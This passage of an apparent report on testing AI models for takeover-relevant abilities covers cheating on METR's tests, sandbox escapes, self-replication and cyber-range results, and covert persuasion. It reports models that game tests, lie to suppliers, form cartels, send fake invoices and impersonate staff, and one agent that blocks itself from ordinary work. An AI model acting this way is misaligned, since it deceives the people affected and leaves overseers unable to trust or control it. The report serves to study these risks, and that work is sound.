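METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate, fully and reliably, frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend across earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic. Anthropic's system card for the model accurately cited METR's testing as consistent with Anthropic's view that progress was on trend, but that consistency does not rule out a more worrying conclusion. Weakness on long research projects suggests that a model would struggle with a long takeover, but software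 tasks do little to test whether it could deceive a finance director.

Cheating caused another problem in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published later in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning. When METR began its standard time-horizon tests, it detected more cheating than it had with any public model tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

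The 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

- Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the general trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Evaluators can't always prevent cheating, but they can decide before the test how to count it, so that nobody is tempted to pick the most convenient figure afterwards.

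Measurement had been easier only a few months earlier. In November 2025, METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an upper estimate of under six hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early Mythos Preview in March 2026, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

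METR's later evaluations used some tasks without a fixed pass mark. METR judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on information from Anthropic and a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such a contest has no maximum score, so it can still separate strong models that have passed every other test, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on a model's ability. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain.

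### What result would stop or delay use

METR's 2024 protocol suggested separate thresholds for holding a model's weights, using the model internally, deploying it and building a more powerful version. This is still good practice, because a developer that sets a threshold only for release has no rule for the weeks before release, when its own staff are using the model. METR also advised developers to allow for how much better tools or further training might improve the model after the test.

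METR offered a very cautious figure of one hour. If a model scored below that, none of those actions seemed likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Leading models now score far above one hour, so the figure is no longer grounds for reassurance, though exceeding it does not mean they are dangerous. METR expected that the right response to a worrying score would often be to pause and build better tests, but it warned that a developer under pressure might design the new tests to produce the result it wanted.

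When a model crosses a threshold, developers often add safeguards rather than halt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released them with extra safeguards.

As with OpenAI's red lines, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Verbal ratings are even harder to use as a stopping rule. Two weeks after releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the summary of the model's alignment risk from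 "low" to "very low" to match another part of the same document.

The wholesaler could set a simpler rule. If the agent changes the accounts even once after the finance director has cancelled its login, it gets no authority to make payments until somebody has fixed the problem and repeated the test. The directors should choose the number of runs carefully, because 20 clean runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 14%. Bringing that below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. The directors should also give the decision to someone other than the manager who wants the agent installed. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it.

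### Containing the tests

In these tests, evaluators ask a capable model, often without its safeguards, to act like an intruder, so they try to run it in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers with dummy data and simulated services. Internet access would make many tests more realistic, because in a real attempt the model would look things up, rent servers and write to people. But it would also let the model reach companies that never agreed to take part.

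Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests built by the same partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, and Anthropic did not find the fourth case, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

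Telling a model that it has no internet access does not contain it. Before each run, evaluators should try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, and they should monitor its connections during the test. Even a correctly configured sandbox may not contain a strong model. During training, Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes, always to finish its assigned task. If a test needs outside information, saved copies of web pages are safer than a live connection.

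Attackers also target evaluators. METR's August 2026 security update reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March. The key worked only for public models. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more serious.

### Whether testing before deployment should be the main check

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, accept that testing before release is necessary. But writing for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, they argue that control should centre on releasing models in stages, monitoring them live, handling incidents and regularly renewing permission to operate. They point out that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only in use, and that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's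 main behavioural tests.

METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol supports part of this argument. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught overt misbehaviour and shared what it found, since this suggested OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to evade monitoring. METR said checking this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in a traditional pre-deployment test. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control.

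The best argument for testing first is that monitoring finds a problem only after the model has real permissions. That may be soon enough for a cancelled job, which staff can restart, but it is too late for stolen weights. Tests also let evaluators tempt a model with things a sensible firm would not leave in its live systems, such as unguarded keys. Anthropic's 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour, but staff did learn from it that the new model was better at hiding side tasks, which is useful to know before relying on a monitor.

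The case of Mythos Preview is good evidence that short tests miss rare failures in long sessions, so a model that passes them should not get every permission at once. The wholesaler could use its tests to decide whether the agent may read the accounts, and let it pay invoices only after several months of monitored work. The wholesaler would need to repeat this process whenever the developer replaced the model.

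## Testing whether a model can obtain money, computing power and copies of itself

An agent that seized the wholesaler's computers would still depend on the wholesaler's bank account, its electricity and its contract with an AI developer, and the directors could cut off all of these. To stay in control for a month against people trying to remove it, the agent would probably need resources of its own. With money, it could buy computing power to run copies of itself, which could do more work and keep going if somebody switched one of them off. Uuk and colleagues argue more generally that resources are useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to acquire them whatever its final goal is.

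Evaluators usually test the ability to get money by giving an agent a business to run. Anthropic described running a small shop in its office as a good preliminary test of whether an AI can manage and acquire economic resources. Tests of whether an agent can obtain computing power and copy itself look more like IT work, such as renting a server and getting a program to run on it.

### Earning money in a simulation

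*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put 16 models in charge of NovaMind, a fictional software start-up with $1 million in cash and no customers, for 500 simulated days. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, rents server capacity and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records and a simulated social media feed. Competitors improve and customers' tastes drift during the simulation. The score is the cash left on the last day, and a company whose cash falls below zero is bankrupt.

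Each of the 16 models had three runs. Only three models finished their best run with at least the $1 million they started with: Claude Fable 5 had $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol had $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 had $2.4 million. Nine others reached day 500 with between $33,000 and $365,000 in their best run, and the remaining four went bankrupt in all three runs.

The models were considerably less reliable than their best runs suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. Fable 5's record is harder to interpret because, as Chen and colleagues note on the project's web page, one of its runs stopped after a refusal and Opus 4.8 took over some of the requests in the other two.

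A simple program with fixed rules and no language model made $15.8 million, more than any agent, but the comparison favoured the program. Chen and colleagues tried different settings for it and reported the best result, whereas an agent had to learn how the market worked while spending its only $1 million. The software around the model also made a large difference. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, perhaps because those tools come with instructions written for software engineering. Low scores are therefore less reliable evidence of these models' abilities than high scores.

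The scoring rule also rewards a model for finishing with a lot of cash, even if it has no customers. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both finished that way in their best runs. A normal owner of a software company would dislike that result, but an agent collecting money for some other purpose would have little use for customers once it had the cash.

*Vending-Bench 2* is a simpler simulation with a longer history. Its developer, Andon Labs, tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The agent gets $500 and a vending machine, and has a simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, and stock and price the goods. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries arrive late.

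Models have improved quickly on this test. Technews's Japanese article *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026) reports that when Andon Labs was building the first version in late 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI about a supposed hack of its bank account. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline. By September 2026, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and used only $104 of computing per simulated year, so in this setting the better agents could earn many times what their computing cost.

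How much of that would carry over to real trade depends partly on how realistic the suppliers are. In CEO-Bench, customers follow explicit rules about price and quality. In Vending-Bench, language models play the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues object that a simulated supplier can reward promises that no real one would believe. Andon Labs' own examples lend this objection some support. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a soda, when the real price was $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. A human sales manager might have asked to see an invoice. But lying can't fully explain high scores, because Andon Labs says that the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, never lied.

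In a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can trade with each other. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and then dictate its prices. The model wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

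The stages from first access to lasting control would not capture this kind of hold over a rival, just as they would not capture control of the wholesaler's cement supplier. To detect it, an evaluator has to track what happens to the other firms in the simulation as well as the agent's bank balance.

The habit also varies between models. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its competitive games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT models got worse, and GPT-6 Sol was the first of them that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Good behaviour by one version of a model in testing is therefore weak evidence that the next version will behave well.

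### Earning money from real customers

Before the harder tests, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a real vending machine run by an AI agent in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic reported that it lost money in its first phase, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson later told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better. Petersson has an interest in the experiment looking good, and an office lunchroom is a very easy market. Andon Labs also gave agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to run, and technews reported in September 2026 that both were still losing money, with high rent and staff to pay.

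In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), a test in which agents had to think of their own businesses. It compared GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2. Each model ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the conditions. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way of taking card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agents could start sub-agents. The agents had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers could not get simply by asking a chatbot. They were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them.

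All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by profit, and Astra came first without selling anything. Faisal reports that Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, filed 21 requests for human help and turned customers away because it read the delivery rule very literally. Andon Labs said Astra had worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable choice, though the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), adds that the company attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. An agent that never spent any of its $1,000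 would have beaten all three models. The ranking is therefore close to useless for judging whether agents can gather resources, and the sales figures are more informative.

Fable 5.2's five businesses spent about $1,711 and brought in $698. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,642, so Fable would still have lost about $70 in total, even if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. The business selling same-day funeral programmes had the highest revenue, $338, but also lost the most money.

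Seventy-seven hours is very little time to make a profit, because a new business pays for its website and first advertisements immediately and earns the money back later, if ever. Eleven sales at a conversion rate of 1.7% implies only about 650 clicks across all five of Fable's businesses, which is little data for learning which advertisements work. Even in simulation, when Chen and colleagues cut CEO-Bench to 50 days, no model they evaluated finished with more cash than it started with. MMM-Bench is good evidence that an agent can invent a lawful business, set it up and sell to strangers within days, since at least one did so repeatedly, but it is poor evidence about whether the same agent would be profitable after six months.

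The ban on cold outreach, meaning unrequested sales messages, removed a cheap way to find customers and left the agents to pay for advertising. All 12 sales came through Google Ads. The ban also removed an obvious opportunity for agents to misbehave. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar experiment without the ban, which gives some idea of what the ban prevented. Seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and had no genuine revenue. One model collected the addresses of job seekers from a public forum and wrote to them so often that somebody started a thread to complain.

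The two experiments used different models and budgets, so they don't isolate the effect of the ban. But they are evidence against the idea that agents would have been profitable if Andon Labs had let them write to people.

Neither experiment's business results include the cost of running the models. Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 on this, nearly eight times the $360 that its agents spent on everything else. This was roughly $130 a day for each agent, even though almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time. An agent with nobody to pay this bill would have to earn that much each day before making any profit. Andon Labs did not publish the running cost for MMM-Bench, but including it would make the losses larger than those in the table.

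### Running a company that already has customers

An agent that took over the wholesaler would inherit its customers, so Skyfall AI is a more relevant case than a three-day-old web shop. This San Francisco start-up buys small online businesses and has a network of AI agents run them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported mixed results in November. Monthly revenue had grown by 127.7% at one business, but at another it was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought the business. The third was too new to assess.

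A human owner sets the direction of these businesses and approves the most important decisions, so this is delegation rather than seizure. Skyfall itself reported the figures, and they cover revenue, which can rise while a business loses money. Without a comparison to a human manager given the same businesses, it is also hard to know how much the agents contributed.

Two of Skyfall's agents kept passing the same website update back and forth, since neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to make the change. The network eventually altered its own rules so that a coordinating agent would settle such disagreements. This was a sensible repair, but it changed who decides what inside a company. An evaluator of a similar system should find out whether the owner has to approve such changes and whether the owner can reverse them.

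Together, the business tests suggest that leading agents can run a simple, established trade at a profit and can sometimes multiply a large sum of money in a simulation. They have not yet reliably supported themselves by starting from nothing and selling to real customers. This is somewhat reassuring about a model that escapes with no money and has to support itself by honest work. It is much less reassuring about an agent inside a working company, which has income whether or not the agent is good at business.

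In every real-money test, the agents also started with a large advantage. Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs gave their agents bank accounts and payment services, so the agents never had to get past banks' identity checks.

### Obtaining computing power and making copies

Fable 5.2's five businesses together took in about $9 an hour before advertising costs. If a server able to run a leading model's weights rents for $20 an hour, the businesses could not have paid to keep even one copy of the model running.

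Copying can be cheaper than this, however, because an agent doesn't always need the weights. The wholesaler's agent runs on a rented model, so it could in principle copy its programs, notes and passwords to a new server and rent the same model through another account. That copy would need only cheap hardware, but the developer could stop it by closing that account.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published *RepliBench*, the best-known set of replication tests. It splits replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping them running there for a long time. There are 86 tasks across these parts, grouped into 20 families. The institute ran them in a sandbox and used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where it could.

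The institute tested five then-leading models and concluded that they posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, although they succeeded at many of the tasks involved and were improving quickly. The models could start rented cloud servers, write programs that spread by copying themselves, and extract model weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up robust copies of themselves that would keep running.

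Splitting self-replication into separate tasks makes it safe to test and shows where an agent gets stuck, but nobody sees the agent carry out the whole process. According to UK AISI, a model that fails any of the tasks probably can't replicate itself, at least by the route the institute had in mind, but even one that passes them all might still fail to put them together.

The route a test assumes matters when the agent already works inside a company. A model that escapes from its developer needs an account with a cloud provider, and failing an identity check could stop it from getting one. The wholesaler's agent already has a small server and works for a firm that has passed such checks, so it could fail the same task in RepliBench and still be at little disadvantage. Evaluators should therefore leave out any step that the agent's job already takes care of, and judge its chances on the remaining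 steps.

An overall score can also be misleading because it doesn't show which tasks a model consistently fails. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks tests relevant to AI takeover, lists a best public score of 68% on *RepliBench*, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model could get that score by succeeding at every task about two times in three, in which case it might manage to replicate with a few more attempts. It could also get that score by always succeeding at two-thirds of the tasks and always failing the rest, in which case it could not replicate if any of the failed tasks were essential. Evaluators need the results for each family of tasks to distinguish these cases.

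There is little public evidence about newer models. The same TakeOverBench page shows no updates for 13 months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of the institute's testing, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* highlighted fast increases in self-replication capabilities among the report's findings. Uuk and colleagues reviewed studies of models available up to mid-2025 and found only two on autonomous replication. The two pointed in opposite directions, so the review rated the evidence "speculative". This rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not imply a low probability.

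Models at the end of 2026 may be able to do tasks that models failed in 2025. Keeping a copy running for weeks is largely a long software job, and METR's time-horizon estimates for software tasks had already risen steeply by March 2026. The agents in MMM-Bench also put working websites online and could start sub-agents, which uses some of the same skills. Passing identity checks, however, depends on what banks and cloud companies do as well as on the model. Most likely, the technical parts of replication have become much easier for models, while their ability to get an account in the first place has improved less. A developer could check this fairly cheaply by running the same 86 tasks on its current model, without its safeguards, and publishing the results for each task family.

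### What honest business cannot show about theft and fraud

An agent inside a company could get money faster by diverting the company's funds than by trading. At £15 an hour, a server costs about £131,000 a year. If the wholesaler sells £50 million of materials a year, that is roughly a quarter of one per cent of its turnover, or 27 invoices at the agent's £5,000 limit. The agent's ability to divert that much unnoticed has little to do with its ability to sell funeral programmes. Tests of honest earning therefore give only a minimum for what an agent could obtain, and one that scores poorly might still obtain more by other means.

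The business tests produced some evidence about dishonesty, mostly by accident. In the experiment without a ban on outreach, Qwen 3.8, a model from Alibaba, sent strangers 50 invoices for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 sent a few more, bringing the total to $12,431. Qwen 3.8's reasoning raised the possibility that this was too aggressive, then concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs halted the run when complaints arrived and cancelled every invoice. That was plainly right, but it means nobody knows how many recipients would have paid. The complaints suggest that the scheme would not have lasted long, because it annoyed people who could easily report it.

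Other cases involved false identity. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent running the Stockholm café wrote to alcohol licensing officials in the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that they would answer a human sooner. After being told to stop, it wrote again under another employee's name. Faisal reports that in MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, while Fable 5.2 refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". These incidents are mainly evidence of propensity, since they show that some agents will deceive outsiders to get a job done, but not whether any agent could deceive a bank for long enough to keep the money.

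Evaluators can't test an agent's ability to steal money by letting it defraud real people. They can simulate the victims, but a language model playing a supplier has already been easy to fool, so a result obtained this way might overstate the danger. Real banks also have fraud teams, so theft could be harder than in a replica where no one is checking. Uuk and colleagues argue that for the most dangerous properties, responsible research may never produce tests that closely match real conditions. Theft seems to be one such case, though probably not the worst, because simulated money is a better substitute for real money than a simulated person is for a real one.

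A reasonable compromise would use the replica of the wholesaler, with experienced accountants and bank staff playing those roles. The evaluators would tell the agent to obtain £10,000 that nobody at the firm had approved, without hinting at how. Some thefts would start with a break-in, which cyber ranges are better suited to measure. For the rest, the evaluators should record how much the agent took and how long it took anyone to notice. They should count only the money that the agent could still spend after the bank staff had a week to trace it.

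## Testing whether a model can gain control of an organisation's computers and influence its people

The wholesaler's agent is allowed to pay invoices of up to £5,000. To get past that limit, it could take over the computers that enforce it or persuade the finance director to raise it. Evaluators test these two routes separately, using break-ins on simulated networks for the first and persuasion experiments for the second. The simulated networks have become fairly realistic, but the persuasion experiments mostly involve strangers with little at stake, so predicting how a finance director would respond takes more guesswork.

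### How a cyber range works

Evaluators long tested models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to find a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the UK AI Security Institute began building larger tests because these puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and took little account of the monitoring a real intruder would face. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing attack and defence, the model has to work through many machines and recover from mistakes, as an intruder in a company would.

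One of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. The agent has to reach a protected database and take its data. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators group the steps into nine milestones and score each run by how many the agent reaches. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

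A range therefore measures both how far the agent got on average and how often it finished. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April 2026. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The three full runs, of 32 steps each, account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed across all ten attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18. At that 30% success rate, the model would have an 83% chance of finishing at least once in five independent, unnoticed attempts, even though the average alone might suggest that it always gets stuck two-thirds of the way through.

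A run can reach a serious outcome without finishing. If an intruder could read the wholesaler's payroll after ten steps, a run that stopped at step 18 would have met the criterion for unauthorised access. Evaluators should decide beforehand which steps correspond to which outcomes.

### The 2026 results

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for the institute's hardest range so far.

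| Range | Model | Runs completed | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (May version) | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (May version) | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
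| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Each model had only ten runs on The Last Ones, so the differences in scores are uncertain. For a score of 3 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%, so the May version's 6 out of 10 could be partly luck. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the Zero Energy results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies, at 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. Completion rates therefore don't distinguish the two models, but GPT-6.2 Astra took well under half as long and cost well under half as much as its predecessor.

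Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the institute spent five months on it, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers did not deliberately leave a weak route for the models to find, so the models had to discover their own. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

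GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, a surprisingly large gap given how similar the two models look on shorter tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network-attack challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. A small difference in reliability can greatly change the success rate of a long attack. An agent that succeeds at each of 32 steps 94% of the time would finish about 14% of its runs, while one that succeeds 99% of the time would finish about 72%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it suggests that results on short puzzles are a poor predictor of a jump in performance on a range. The institute also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

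Models also improved faster than the institute forecast. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that pace.

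### How far the range results apply to a real company

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure capability. Someone using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would run into refusals and monitoring. The institute also told the models to attack, so the results don't show whether a model would break in without being told to.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding, and that setting off an alarm had no consequences for an agent. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network has fewer ways in but is easier to explore. The models had no internet access, which probably made their task harder. The institute considers the results a lower bound.

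A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login credentials. This makes the result weaker evidence that a model could break in from outside. But the wholesaler's agent starts inside, so the error made the test more realistic for that case. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

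Irregular's evaluation is harder to reconcile with Zero Energy. In it, GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The extra starting access in Zero Energy may explain part of the difference. The evaluators may also mean different things by "hardened", since a network can follow many good practices and still contain a weakness nobody knows about. Until both teams test the same network, it would be unwise to assume that these models can get into any well-defended company.

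The result matters more for OpenAI's "Critical" threshold than this disagreement might suggest, because OpenAI also applies the threshold to a model that can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is evidence that the Astra models can do this. Success on one range gives little evidence about whether they meet the threshold's other test, finding and exploiting new flaws across many real systems.

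An ordinary wholesaler is probably less secure than Zero Energy. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most models that reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026 got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. An agent also wouldn't need much money. The median cost of $168 is less than Claude Fable 5.2 lost on its average business in MMM-Bench, so an agent that can't yet make a profit legitimately might still be able to afford several break-ins.

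The agent counted as controlling the wholesaler's computers if, for 24 hours, it decided who could log in and the IT manager could not overrule it. The Astra models very likely have the skill to reach that position at many firms. It is less certain that they could hold it for 24 hours, because nobody in Zero Energy tried to take the network back. Irregular's scores give some reason for doubt. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks about getting in, but scored almost the same on the challenges about avoiding detection (52% against 51%).

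### Changing strangers' minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted ratings on average, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI shifted them.

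| Human persuaders | Number | Shift towards the proposal | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The human debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

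The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate.

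In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by about 21p, and professional canvassers whose firm used to fundraise for the charity increased it by about 7p.

These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants got a second £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

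All these participants had agreed to a conversation about a particular subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. After a four-week settling-in period, some participants spent eight weeks with a version instructed to argue quietly against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the topic only where it fitted naturally.

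The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). A single open conversation on the same topic moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert version changed votes for a hypothetical payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation changed them by 21 points.

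Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added features halfway through to prompt more talk about economics. But participants whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded, so passing mentions were probably a weak way to persuade people. Participants also rated the covert version as more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to keep using it.

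A smaller experiment in the same study is more relevant to an office. Before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. The wholesaler's finance director is in much the same position because they ask the agent about payments every morning, so an agent with the goal of steering payments would not have to wait for the subject to come up.

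### From a stranger to a finance director

A finance director would be harder for an agent to influence than these participants, who gave up at most £1 and didn't have to justify their opinions to anyone. A director who approves a bad £50,000 payment may have to explain it to the board, and can check the bank statement or ask a colleague before deciding. The AI's speed would also help it less, because a director can leave a long email until the afternoon.

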